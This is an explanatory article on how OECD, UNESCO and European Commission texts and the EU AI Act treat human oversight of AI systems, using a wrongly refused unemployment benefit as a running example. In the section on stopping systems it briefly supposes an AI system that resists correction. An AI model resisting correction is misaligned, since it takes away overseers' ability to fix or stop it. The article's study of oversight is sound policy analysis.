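# Human oversight of AI systems in OECD, UNESCO and European Commission policy: validating, monitoring, intervening, restricting and shutting down

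## What does it mean for people to oversee an AI system?

Human oversight covers arrangements that let people understand, check, correct, limit or stop an AI system. The OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that sets economic standards), UNESCO (the United Nations agency for education, science and culture) and the European Commission (the executive arm of the European Union) all ask for it, and the EU has written it into law in its AI Act. The central claim is that oversight protects human rights. If a machine makes a wrong decision about someone, a person should be able to notice and correct it.

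Researchers have spent decades studying how people supervise automatic equipment in aircraft, nuclear plants and factories. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work and defines oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. Under this definition, oversight must also be deliberate, meaning that an organisation assigns the job to particular people and trains them for it. It is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a less demanding definition in which at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Because a person could do all of this without changing anything,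 the EDPS calls oversight "effective" only when it has a real, positive influence on outcomes.

### A refused benefit claim

Someone who has lost a job applies for unemployment benefit. The benefits agency uses an AI system that reads the application, works out whether the applicant qualifies, for how long and for how much, and sends a recommendation to a case handler. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance includes a nearly identical system among its examples of high-risk AI systems, the AI Act's label for systems subject to its strict duties. Suppose the system recommends refusal because a payroll record shows wages in a month for which the applicant declared none. The record is wrong because a former employer filed an old payment under the wrong month.

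Validation means that a person reviews and approves an output before it takes effect. Here the case handler opens the file before any letter goes out and sees that two records conflict. The handler then calls the employer and rejects the recommendation, so the applicant may never learn that anything went wrong.

Monitoring means watching a system in use, live or through its records, to detect errors, harm and drift (a loss of accuracy as conditions change). A supervisor who reads the weekly refusal figures will not spot one misfiled payment in them, but might well notice refusals rising among seasonal workers whose employers file late, and ask why.

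Intervention means changing, overriding or reversing a system's output or course of action. If the refusal has already gone out and the applicant appeals, an official reverses it and pays the arrears. This repairs most of the damage, but it may not undo the effects of missing a month's rent.

Restricting a system means limiting where, when, for what purpose or with what powers it may operate. The agency could bar the software from recommending refusal when income records conflict, and have it pass those files to a person. The EDPS proposes this kind of handover for welfare systems, using the same example of conflicting income records, and warns agencies not to assume that a system will hand over hard cases unless someone has built it to do so.

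Deactivation means halting a running system, whether its operator, its provider or a public authority gives the order. If the whole payroll feed turns out to be corrupt, the agency switches the software off. The system then needs to be in a safe state, where it causes no further danger. A benefits office has to plan for this, because switching off software that also releases payments could leave thousands of people without money. A safe stop would keep existing payments running and send new claims to staff.

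### The Commission's list of February 2020

These five duties come out of a shorter list in the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a consultation document that set out options for a future law. The Commission proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk applications only, and human oversight stood among them beside rules on training data, record-keeping, information for users, accuracy and remote biometric identification. An application would generally count as high-risk if both its sector and its particular use carried significant risks. A fault in a hospital's appointment software would normally fall short, although healthcare is a risky sector. The Commission expected the right kind and degree of oversight to vary with the use and its effects, and it gave four possible forms:

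1. The output has no effect until a person has reviewed and validated it. Only a human, for instance, may reject an application for social security benefits.
2. The output takes effect at once, but a person can review it afterwards. An AI system may process the refusal of a credit card on this condition.
3. A person watches the system while it runs and can intervene in real time and deactivate it. A driverless car has a stop button or procedure for the moment when a human judges the car unsafe.
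4. Designers build in operating constraints. A driverless car stops in low visibility, when its sensors become less reliable, or keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front.

Both refusals deny someone money, but the Commission placed the human check before the benefit refusal takes effect and after the credit card refusal does. It did not explain its choice for each example. The most likely reason is the harm a wrong refusal could do before it is corrected. Many benefit claimants cannot wait for food and rent, whereas people can usually wait a few weeks for a credit card. The benefit example also covers only rejections, so as worded it could allow a system to grant claims without human review.

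The car's stop button works only if someone is alert enough to press it, whereas the low-visibility rule works even if the passenger is asleep, because people set it in advance. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, make a similar point about emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, though a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. They count such advance limits as human control over a running system only if people can later revise them in response to how the system behaves; otherwise they regard the limits as ordinary design.

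Sorting the list by what a person does gives five duties: validating, monitoring, intervening, restricting and shutting down. Approval in advance is validation. Review afterwards leads to intervention, since a review that could not change the refusal would not help the applicant. The Commission's driverless car example combines monitoring, intervening and deactivating, but a supervisor who monitors refusal figures may have no authority to intervene in a case, and a case handler who can overturn a refusal may have no authority to deactivate the system. Restriction includes the operating constraints that the White Paper places at the design stage, but an agency or regulator can also narrow a system's use years after launch.

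"Validation" also has a technical meaning in engineering. The European Commission's *Article 3* text of the AI Act defines "validation data", which developers use to evaluate and tune a model during training. This is different from a person validating a benefit decision, and "testing" is the better word for checks on a model before release.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Much of the literature describes oversight by a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and produces an output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the term to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises the consequential act, and to machine learning, where people's responses help to train the model.

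The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy statement that welcomed an expert group's ethics guidelines, gives the standard European definitions. Human-in-the-loop means that people intervene in every decision cycle, which the Commission considered impossible or undesirable in many cases. Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it in operation. Human-in-command, a broader term, means that people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it. In the benefits agency, the case handler who signs every refusal is in the loop, and the supervisor who reviews the weekly figures is on the loop. The director is in command because they can decide that software should not judge claims at all.

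Alongside these definitions, the Commission said that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. An agency whose staff stop approving each application therefore needs to test its system more and govern it more strictly.

Baum and Laux find the "loop" terms too vague for building or regulating AI systems, because writers use "human-in-the-loop" for both an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose a causal test instead. A person is in the loop, and works as a gate, if the system cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop, and works as a switch, if the system produces a decision by default but the person can prevent or change it.

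The difference is easy to miss on a screen. Suppose the agency's software shows the case handler a list of proposed refusals. With a gate, each letter waits for the handler's click. With a switch, every letter goes out at midnight unless the handler has stopped it. An older scale of automation places these arrangements one step apart, as if the switch gave the machine only a little more authority, but the difference is large for the applicant. When the handler falls ill or has too many files, the claim stays undecided under the gate but is refused under the switch. A delay can also hurt the applicant, but the agency can see a queue of unanswered claims, while a refusal nobody has read looks the same as a finished case.

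A gate guarantees that a person acts, but that person may give the decision very little thought. The AI Act's oversight provision, in the European Commission's *Article 14* text, requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. According to the EDPS, if a case handler accepts a recommendation mainly because a computer produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if the organisation formally assigns it to a person. Baum and Laux likewise treat the right causal position as insufficient by itself, since the person also needs information, ability and authority. Experimenters have directly tested how often reviewers defer to bad recommendations.

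### Who carries the duties

The AI Act divides responsibility mainly between two parties. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than purely personal activity. In the example, a software company is the provider and the benefits agency is the deployer. An agency that commissions its own system and runs it under its own name is both. The case handler is the overseer, the person the agency assigns to oversee the system.

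This division follows a principle from the European Commission's White Paper that each obligation should fall on whoever is best placed to deal with the risk. Only the software company can build a working override into the product. But a handler with two minutes per file can make little use of even a good override, and only the agency can decide how many files a handler must clear in a day.

Gaube and colleagues divide the work further, into three layers. One person corrects individual outputs in real time, another studies the system's behaviour over weeks and has it retrained or redesigned, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual obligations. Most agencies will need all three. The handler who overturns the misfiled-payment refusal has helped one applicant, but the software will make the same recommendation for the next late filing unless the correction reaches the people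 who maintain it.

### Which rights, and by what route

In EU texts, "fundamental rights" are the human rights that the EU's Charter protects. *Recital 58* of the AI Act, one of the law's explanatory paragraphs, describes benefit applicants as typically dependent on the money and vulnerable in relation to the authorities. It lists social protection, non-discrimination, human dignity and an effective remedy among the rights at risk. In its opinion on the White Paper, the EDPS (2020) had also named due process, private life and the protection of personal data. The White Paper added risks to physical safety, such as an autonomous car misidentifying an object on the road and causing an accident.

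Oversight could protect these rights by catching errors, giving affected people a hearing, keeping someone accountable, and preventing irreversible harm.

| Right | What could go wrong | Duties that bear on it | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social protection | A qualified applicant gets no benefit | Validation, intervention | Catching an error |
| Non-discrimination | Wrongful refusals cluster in one group | Monitoring, restriction | Catching an error across many cases |
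| Due process and remedy | The applicant cannot contest the refusal | Intervention | Hearing; answerability |
| Privacy | The system uses data it should not have | Restriction | Preventing irreversible harm |
| Life and safety | A driverless car misreads the road | Monitoring, restriction, deactivation | Preventing irreversible harm |
| Dignity | Nobody considers the applicant as a person | Validation, intervention | Hearing; answerability |

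Catching errors is the most familiar of these, and how it works depends on the right at stake. A case handler can find a wrong payroll entry in a single file. Discrimination is rarely visible in one file, because each refusal may look defensible on its own. Someone has to compare figures for many applicants to see that refusals fall more heavily on one group. An agency that relies only on case-by-case approval could therefore approve a discriminatory pattern.

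A hearing lets people supply facts that a system lacks, however accurate the system is. The applicant with the misfiled payment, for example, knows something the agency's records do not contain, but that knowledge can affect the decision only if an official listens and has the power to act on it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people rights against certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The European Commission summarised these in 2019 as the rights to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision.

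Answerability gives the applicant, a court or a parliament someone to question. But Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm without having the means to do so. The EDPS compares this with the label "pilot error", which can draw attention to the most visible person and away from poor training, bad procedures and badly designed controls. It therefore matters to the benefit applicant that the managers who bought the system and set the workload are questioned as well as the case handler.

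Oversight can prevent irreversible harm only if it happens early enough. The EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still act before the output takes effect. Reviewing a sample of past decisions is cheaper, but it finds harm only after it has happened and may miss everyone outside the sample. Even a prompt human check can come too late. For example, if a police system picks out the wrong person, an officer's assessment leads to their release only after they have been arrested and searched.

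Privacy is the hardest concern to fit into this scheme. The intrusion often happens when a system collects or combines personal data, before there is any output for a person to approve, and human review exposes the same data to another person. Limits on what data the system may collect and use protect privacy more than human review of its conclusions does.

Overseers cannot prevent some harms. Human Rights Watch argued that the safeguards in the EU's AI rules were too narrow to protect the rights to social security and an adequate standard of living in automated welfare, since benefit cuts and existing discrimination shape the systems from the start. If an eligibility rule is unjustly harsh, a case handler who checks a refusal against it will still find the refusal correct. When the system itself is at fault, the people who work with it may not know what to look for. The EU's Agency for Fundamental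 Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and found that many who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically.

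## What do the OECD, UNESCO and the European Commission ask for?

All three bodies want people to keep authority over AI systems, but they emphasize different measures. The OECD asks for ways to override a misbehaving system and retire it safely. UNESCO wants a person to make the final decision when an error could cost a life or be hard to reverse, and wants someone to be accountable for every system. The expert group that advised the European Commission wrote an oversight checklist for companies and public bodies, which includes a question about a stop button. All of these texts are voluntary.

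### Where the texts come from

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019, was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A month later, the leaders of the G20, a forum of large economies, welcomed a version of its principles. Five principles apply to "AI actors", the OECD's term for everyone with an active role in a system's life, from developers to the organisations that run it. Five recommendations concern government policy, such as research funding and training for workers. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and made broader changes, including to the text on oversight, in May 2024.

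An OECD recommendation has no legal force. Governments that adhere to it make a political commitment, and the OECD expects them to do their best to carry it out. *Evolving with innovation* (2024), an OECD blog post about the revision, reports that 47 jurisdictions had adhered, including the EU. It defends voluntary principles, arguing that each country can fit them to its own laws and move at a pace it can manage.

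UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which all 193 member states adopted in November 2021, reached far more countries but is also voluntary. UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from the June 2021 negotiations, asked states to apply the recommendation "on a voluntary basis" by passing laws or taking other steps.

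In June 2018 the European Commission set up the independent High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. The group published its Ethics Guidelines in 2019 with a trial list of questions. More than 350 stakeholders took part in the trial, according to the Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). The group presented the final list in July 2020. The Guidelines and ALTAI are expert advice, separate from the Commission's own plans for a law, which include the four forms of oversight in its White Paper.

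### Who makes the decision

In 2019 the OECD asked AI actors to respect human rights and put safeguards in place, but it named only one safeguard, "capacity for human determination". The 2024 revision changed this to "capacity for human agency and oversight". The Recommendation defines five other terms but neither of these phrases, so readers have to rely on their ordinary meaning. Determining a benefit claim means deciding it, as a case handler does after reading the file. Oversight also covers a supervisor who studies the weekly refusal figures without opening any files. The new wording is therefore broader, but it may protect individual applicants less.

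OECD (2024), a report to the ministers who approved the revision, gives misuse as the main reason for the change. People can use a system for tasks its designers never intended, criminals can use it for cyber-attacks or disinformation, and ordinary users can make mistakes with it. Principle 1.2 now lists these risks. This part of the report does not discuss systems that work as their owners intend but wrongly refuse someone. The principle still covers such systems, because the OECD presents misuse as one risk among others and asks for respect for human rights generally.

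The OECD, however, names oversight only as an example of a safeguard. It asks for mechanisms "such as" human agency and oversight, and expects AI actors to fit them to the situation and to what current technology allows. A benefits agency could therefore argue that regular testing for bias is enough in its context. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) warns more broadly that such rules risk giving legal force to vague or inconsistent meanings of "human oversight". The paper distinguishes oversight from control and notes that people often cannot supervise and control a system in real time. Without a definition, one manager may take oversight to mean real-time control that no employee could exercise, while another may think a yearly review is enough.

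UNESCO kept the phrase "human determination" and applied it to particular decisions. Under its principle on proportionality, a person should have the final say where a decision may involve life and death, or where its effects are irreversible or hard to reverse. Under the heading "Human oversight and determination", UNESCO accepts that people may sometimes choose to rely on AI because it works better, but the choice to cede control in limited contexts stays with them. It adds that "as a rule" people should not hand over life-and-death decisions to AI.

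These two passages do not quite fit together, because the first has no exceptions and the second clearly allows some. Emergency braking, for example, happens too fast for anyone to approve. Read strictly, the first passage rules it out, but a regulator could treat it as a sensible exception under the second. The maker of an autonomous weapon could also ask for an exception, and UNESCO gives no specific test for telling the two cases apart. Its only guidance is general: weigh tensions between principles in context and stay within human rights law.

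It is also unclear whether a benefit refusal counts as hard to reverse. An agency can pay arrears, but it cannot easily give back a home the applicant lost in the meantime. UNESCO lists welfare, policing, employment, health care and the courts among the uses that are sensitive for human rights. It asks governments to have oversight authorities monitor the social and economic effects of these uses, but such monitoring does not require a person to approve each refusal. The Commission's White Paper is clearer for the applicant, because in one of its examples a human must approve any rejected claim.

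UNESCO is firmest about medicine. It wants humans "always" to take the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, with AI systems assisting. This requires human validation for a minor prescription as much as for major surgery. The requirement could become hard to defend in places with few doctors, where waiting for a human decision may mean going without treatment, a risk UNESCO does not discuss.

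The European expert group let organisations choose among approaches to oversight instead of sorting decisions in this way. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, a web page that summarises the group's work, lists human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as approaches to proper oversight. The group paired oversight with "human agency", meaning that a system should help people make their own informed decisions. According to Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020), a law-firm summary of ALTAI, one of the group's questions on this point is whether the designers meant the system to interact with people, guide their decisions or make decisions that affect others. The benefits agency would have to answer yes, and then consider how the software influences the case handler as well as how it affects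 the applicant.

### Challenging a wrong output

A right to challenge an output is of little use to someone who does not know what went into it. Principle 1.3 of the OECD Recommendation therefore covers both explanation and challenge. In 2019 the OECD wanted people harmed by a system to be able to challenge the outcome using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. Since the 2024 revision, the principle has been that AI actors should give a plain explanation of the data, factors and logic "where feasible and useful", and should separately give people the information they need to challenge an output.

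If the agency says it cannot explain to the applicant with the misfiled payment how its model weighs hundreds of factors, the "feasible" qualifier gives the agency an excuse. It should still tell the applicant that a payroll record shows wages for the month in question, because the applicant could not contest the refusal without knowing that. This may be all the applicant needs, but it might arrive in a form that only a lawyer or an engineer can follow, because the request for plain language is in the other half of the principle.

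UNESCO, unlike the OECD, asks for someone to receive the challenge and answer it. It wants people to know when AI has informed a decision and to have access to the reasons when the decision affects their rights. They should then be able to put their case to a designated member of staff who can "review and correct the decision". This is full intervention, and the role closely matches the official the benefit applicant needs. UNESCO also wants people to be able to refuse to deal with an AI system that imitates a human and ask for a person instead. However, it sets no deadline for the review and does not ask the agency to keep paying during the review.

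The European texts place redress under accountability, the last of the group's seven requirements. According to the law-firm summary, ALTAI also asks organisations whether they have a process to "test, monitor, address, and rectify" possible violations of free expression and assembly. The group had less need to create a right of appeal because EU data protection law already let people contest certain fully automated decisions.

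### Stopping a system

The OECD's 2019 principles contained nothing specific about stopping AI systems. Since 2024, principle 1.4 has called for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. As background, the report to ministers cites governments' discussions of whether humans might lose control of AI systems, above all at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and the further summits planned in Korea and France.

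This is hard to reconcile with the OECD blog post on the revision, which says the principles address tangible risks such as cyber-attacks, misuse and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios". Many people in 2024 would have called loss of control hypothetical. The post gives its writers' views, not necessarily the OECD's, which may explain the difference. The adopted wording covers both kinds of risk. "Undesired behaviour" could mean an AI system that resists correction or benefits software that starts refusing seasonal workers because their employers file late.

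Overriding a system is a form of intervention, repairing it deals with the cause of a fault, and decommissioning it ends its working life. The OECD lists decommissioning as the last phase, after operation and monitoring, and notes that the decision to retire a system can come at any time during operation. The benefits agency with a corrupt payroll feed needs a temporary halt, with the software switched off on Monday and back on when the feed works again. One can read "overridden" broadly enough to cover this, but the OECD does not mention temporary halts.

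The final principle includes the word "safely" and the phrase "as appropriate", neither of which was in the outline in the report to ministers. "Safely" is an improvement, because an abrupt shutdown can itself do harm. "As appropriate" weakens the request, because an organisation can decide for itself that a system needs no such mechanism.

Principle 1.4 also does not specify who should stop a system. The OECD asks AI actors to provide the safeguards in principle 1.2, but in principle 1.4 it asks only that mechanisms "should be in place". A background note printed with the Recommendation describes systems that people can override "by human interaction". The principle itself omits those words, so an automatic cut-out with no human involvement would seem to satisfy it. That may be the best design for a machine that fails in milliseconds, but when an agency's software is refusing valid claims,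 someone has to notice the problem and have the authority to act.

None of the 141 paragraphs in UNESCO's Recommendation mentions a stop button, an override or a shutdown procedure. Under the nearest provision, public authorities should assess their existing and proposed AI systems and prohibit the use of any that would violate human rights obligations. For a system already in service, that would mean stopping its use. The 2021 draft also lists "end-of-use" and "termination" among the stages of a system's life to which ethical questions apply. If ceding control is always a human choice, people presumably have to be able to take control back.

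That last step is an inference, not something UNESCO states. UNESCO covers the decision to stop a system but leaves the practical side to others. This omission matters because a ministry may have the right to ban a system and still find that its contract gives only the supplier the means to turn it off, or that other services now depend on it.

The expert group was the most practical of the three. Its 2019 trial list asked organisations whether they had a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. It also asked whether this would abort all or part of the process, or hand control to a person. The second question is more useful for the benefits agency, because answering it means working out in advance how to halt refusals while payments continue. The group's Guidelines also include a fallback plan among the requirements for robustness. A system in trouble might switch to simple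 fixed rules, or wait for a human operator before continuing. Answering yes does not prove that the stop button works, and the EU did not give such controls legal force for high-risk systems until Article 14 of the AI Act.

### Who answers for the result

UNESCO's oversight principle centres on responsibility. It says governments should ensure that it is always possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility, at any stage of a system's life, to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". UNESCO also says that an AI system can never take over ultimate responsibility, and it asks states not to give AI systems legal personality. Under this principle, an agency could not tell the benefit applicant that nobody is to blame because the computer made the decision.

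The phrase "legal entities" means that the answerable party can be a company or a public body as well as an individual. This is probably sensible, since a rule limited to individuals could put all the blame on the case handler. UNESCO assigns responsibility according to each party's role and asks governments to clarify their liability laws where necessary, but it does not settle how the agency and its software supplier should divide the blame.

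UNESCO also takes an unusually broad view of who should oversee AI. Besides oversight by individuals, it includes "inclusive public oversight, as appropriate". This could mean a data protection authority that inspects the benefits agency, or a published assessment that claimants' groups can criticise. Public oversight can address problems that a case handler cannot, such as an eligibility rule that is harsh but correctly applied.

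The OECD holds AI actors accountable according to their roles and the context. It asks them to keep systems traceable by recording data, processes and decisions, so that someone can later work out how an output came about. Without such records, the official who handles the appeal might never find out that the refusal came from one payroll entry. The OECD also asks AI actors to manage risks continuously through every phase of a system's life. These two requests are the closest it comes to asking for monitoring. Both were listed under safety in 2019, and the OECD moved them to the accountability principle in 2024 because they matter for all the other principles as well.

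The table sets the three approaches side by side. The European column combines the Guidelines with the trial and final lists of questions.

| | OECD | UNESCO | High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Not named since "human determination" went in 2024 | Final human decision where effects are irreversible or lives at stake; always in diagnosis and treatment | One option (human-in-the-loop) |
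| Monitoring | Through traceability and continuous risk management | All phases, especially in public services | One option (human-on-the-loop) |
| Intervention | Override and repair; information for a challenge | Staff member who can review and correct a decision | Human-on-the-loop; redress |
| Restriction | Only indirectly, through safeguards against unintended uses | No social scoring or mass surveillance; public bodies prohibit uses that violate rights | Human-in-command: people decide when and how to use a system |
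| Deactivation | Safe decommissioning | No mechanism named | Stop button or procedure (2019 trial list) |
| Who should act | AI actors, by role; nobody named for override | Mainly governments; also AI actors | Organisations that develop, buy or use AI |
| Human-rights basis | Human rights, democratic values and labour rights | Human dignity and international human rights law | EU fundamental rights |
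| Legal force | None; political commitment | None; voluntary | None; self-assessment |
| Main qualifiers | "as appropriate"; "where feasible and useful" | "as a rule"; "as appropriate" | Organisations select the questions that suit them |

The qualifiers have different effects. "As a rule" sets a default, so whoever wants an exception has to justify it. "As appropriate" sets no default, so an agency without any override can say that it considered the matter and found none appropriate. "Consistent with the state of the art" can excuse an organisation when no good tool exists, but not once one does.

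### Turning principles into questions

UNESCO planned two tools to help governments apply its Recommendation. The Readiness Assessment rates a whole country on several dimensions, including its laws, technology, education and economy. The Ethical Impact Assessment evaluates a particular AI system. For the benefits software, a readiness assessment might show that no authority in the country has the skills to inspect the software, and an impact assessment might show that it will refuse seasonal workers too often.

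Under UNESCO's plan, the impact assessment should identify risks to human rights, especially for people in vulnerable situations, and measures to prevent and monitor them. It should set up oversight mechanisms that let outsiders examine the data, algorithms and design. Developers should test systems that may endanger human rights before release, in real-world conditions if necessary. UNESCO also wants public authorities to ask whether they should use AI for the task at all before they take on any of the five duties.

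ALTAI is a tool for individual organisations. According to the law-firm summary, they first assess fundamental rights, then answer questions on the expert group's seven requirements, from human agency and oversight to accountability. The group gathered feedback on its trial list through an online survey, in-depth interviews with European organisations and an online forum. It then shortened the list, separated legal obligations from recommendations more clearly, and used fewer ambiguous adjectives. The OECD and UNESCO often use "appropriate", and their texts might also have been clearer with fewer such adjectives.

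The group lets organisations take whatever elements of ALTAI they find relevant and add others. This makes the list usable by both a hospital and a bank, but it also lets an organisation skip questions it would rather not answer. Self-assessment also depends on people knowing how to assess risks to rights, and FRA found that many do not. For example, a benefits agency that has never compared refusal rates between groups may honestly report that its software respects the right to social protection. UNESCO tries to guard against this by asking for outside review and for openness to the public "where appropriate".

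### How the OECD and UNESCO check uptake

UNESCO leaves most of the checking to governments, asking each state to monitor and evaluate its own AI ethics policies credibly and openly, using both quantitative and qualitative evidence. It wants vulnerable people to take part in the evaluation. UNESCO offers methods, training materials and examples of good practice, and suggests that states consider creating an ethics commission or an observatory. Its readiness assessment gives a government a baseline for measuring later progress, but it covers the country's institutions, so a high score would be little evidence that a given agency's staff can overturn a refusal.

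The OECD has run a survey of national AI policies since 2020. Twice a year it invites officials in about 70 jurisdictions to report new policies, with details such as the budget and the target group, and it publishes the answers in an online database. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives, 850 of them reported by the EU and the 46 governments then adhering to the Recommendation. Forty-one of those governments had a national AI strategy. The OECD concluded from this evidence that adherents were making progress on all five principles for AI actors.

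The survey counts policies, so it is weak evidence about oversight. Among its examples of progress on principle 1.2, the OECD lists a rights assessment for algorithms that it describes as mandatory for Dutch public authorities, a trust label in Türkiye and an American initiative against discrimination in hiring. The OECD does not describe any of these as giving a person the power to decide a case or override a system, although it had named "human determination" as the safeguard. It acknowledged that most initiatives under this principle were non-binding guidelines and that few countries had mechanisms to evaluate their own AI strategies.

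A second OECD tool, the AI Incidents Monitor, tracks harm directly by collecting incidents from press reports worldwide. Because it relies on the press, it can pick up a scandal that affects thousands of families but will miss a wrongful refusal that no journalist hears about. The OECD's next formal report on the Recommendation is due by May 2029, five years after the revision, and will be the first to cover the clause on overriding and decommissioning. After that, the OECD has to report only once every ten years.

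## How did the European guidance become law, and when does it apply?

The EU's AI Act made human oversight of high-risk AI systems a legal duty in 2024, but the duty does not apply yet. An amendment of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Public bodies whose systems are already in service have until August 2030. The Act omits the strongest protection among the White Paper's examples, that only a human may reject an application for social security benefits.

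### From the White Paper to the AI Act

The Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amended it over the next three years, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

The legislators kept most of the proposal's article on human oversight. They changed the requirement that overseers "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations to a requirement that they "properly understand" the relevant ones. This is more realistic, since even the engineers who build a large model do not fully understand it. The legislators also added that a system must halt in a safe state, and they required deployers to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority, which the proposal had mentioned only in an explanatory recital.

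The White Paper's four forms of oversight ended up in different places.

| White Paper (2020) | Place in the AI Act | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| A person validates the output before it takes effect | Article 14(5) | Required only for remote biometric identification |
| A person reviews the output afterwards | Article 14(4)(d) | The overseer must be able to reverse an output, but need not review every one |
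| A person watches in real time and can deactivate the system | Article 14(4)(a) and (e) | Covers all high-risk systems, "as appropriate and proportionate" |
| Designers build in operating constraints | Article 14(3)(a) and Recital 73 | Built-in measures "when technically feasible"; only the recital mentions constraints |

The first row matters most to a benefit applicant. Under Article 14, an agency could let its software send refusal letters without prior human approval, as long as a case handler could stop or reverse them. The AI Act contains no general rule that a person must approve a decision first, but the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions might still forbid sending the letters this way.

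There is a reasonable case for not requiring prior human approval for every system, since one article has to cover exam marking, border control and surgical robots, and prior approval would be useless or dangerous for some of them. The drawback is that the Act mostly guarantees that people can intervene, without ensuring that they do. For example, a handler's power to reverse a refusal doesn't help the applicant if the handler never opens the file.

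### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 mainly binds the provider. The 2026 amendment did not change it, as the consolidated text on the European Commission's website shows.

Its first paragraph requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act does not define "effectively". If courts adopt the EDPS's test of a real, positive influence on outcomes, an override that takes twenty minutes to operate would probably fail it in a busy benefits office.

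Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, a provider could foresee that case handlers might misuse the software by approving fifty recommendations with one click. Oversight is meant in particular for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The software company therefore still has to fix a known fault in how it matches payroll records, even if handlers could in principle spot each mistake.

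Under the third paragraph, oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can achieve this in two ways, and may use either or both:

- It can build measures into the system before sale, "when technically feasible". The benefits software might refuse to issue a recommendation when income records conflict.
- It can identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The manual might instead tell the agency to have a person check such files.

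A built-in control is more reliable because it doesn't depend on people remembering the manual. In its ordinary meaning, "technically feasible" covers technical obstacles, not expense. But a provider that finds a built-in control too expensive may still be able to leave it out, since the paragraph lets it rely on the second kind of measure alone if that is enough for the risk.

The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable an overseer to do:

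1. Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system makes recommendations for a person to decide on.
3. Interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows "87%", the case handler needs to know whether this is the chance that the applicant is ineligible or the share of the form that the software could read.
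4. Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The second ability is the weakest. A provider might try to satisfy it with a warning on the login screen, and a person can know about automation bias and still give in to it.

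The Act requires all five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". This lets a provider adapt them, so an exam-marking tool might need only a way to pause the marking. It also lets a provider argue that an ability is unnecessary. Leaving one out should be harder to justify as the possible harm grows, because the third paragraph ties oversight to risk. But the provider is the first to judge whether an ability is needed, and for most listed uses the Act lets providers assess their own compliance.

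The fifth paragraph adds, with exceptions, that two people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it.

### What the deployer has to do

*Article 26* of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Unlike the five abilities, this duty is not qualified by "as appropriate". A benefits agency could not satisfy it by assigning oversight to a junior clerk who needs a manager's signature to depart from the software's recommendation, because the clerk would lack authority.

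"Necessary" is still a loose standard, because the Act sets no minimum training and no limit on how many files a handler must clear in a day, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. The best legal argument for giving handlers more time may be in another part of the same article, which requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions state that checking a conflict between income records takes ten minutes, an agency that allows two minutes is in a weak legal position. However, a provider that wants to sell its software as a way to save staff time has little reason to write such an instruction.

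The 2026 amendment softened a related rule for staff in general. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". Now they have to take measures to support its development, and the European Parliament and Council added that providers and deployers need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The stricter duty for people who oversee high-risk systems remains, so an agency has to treat them differently from colleagues who use AI to draft emails.

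Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or price life and health insurance. A private employer that sorts job applications with AI must assign a competent overseer but does not have to carry out this assessment.

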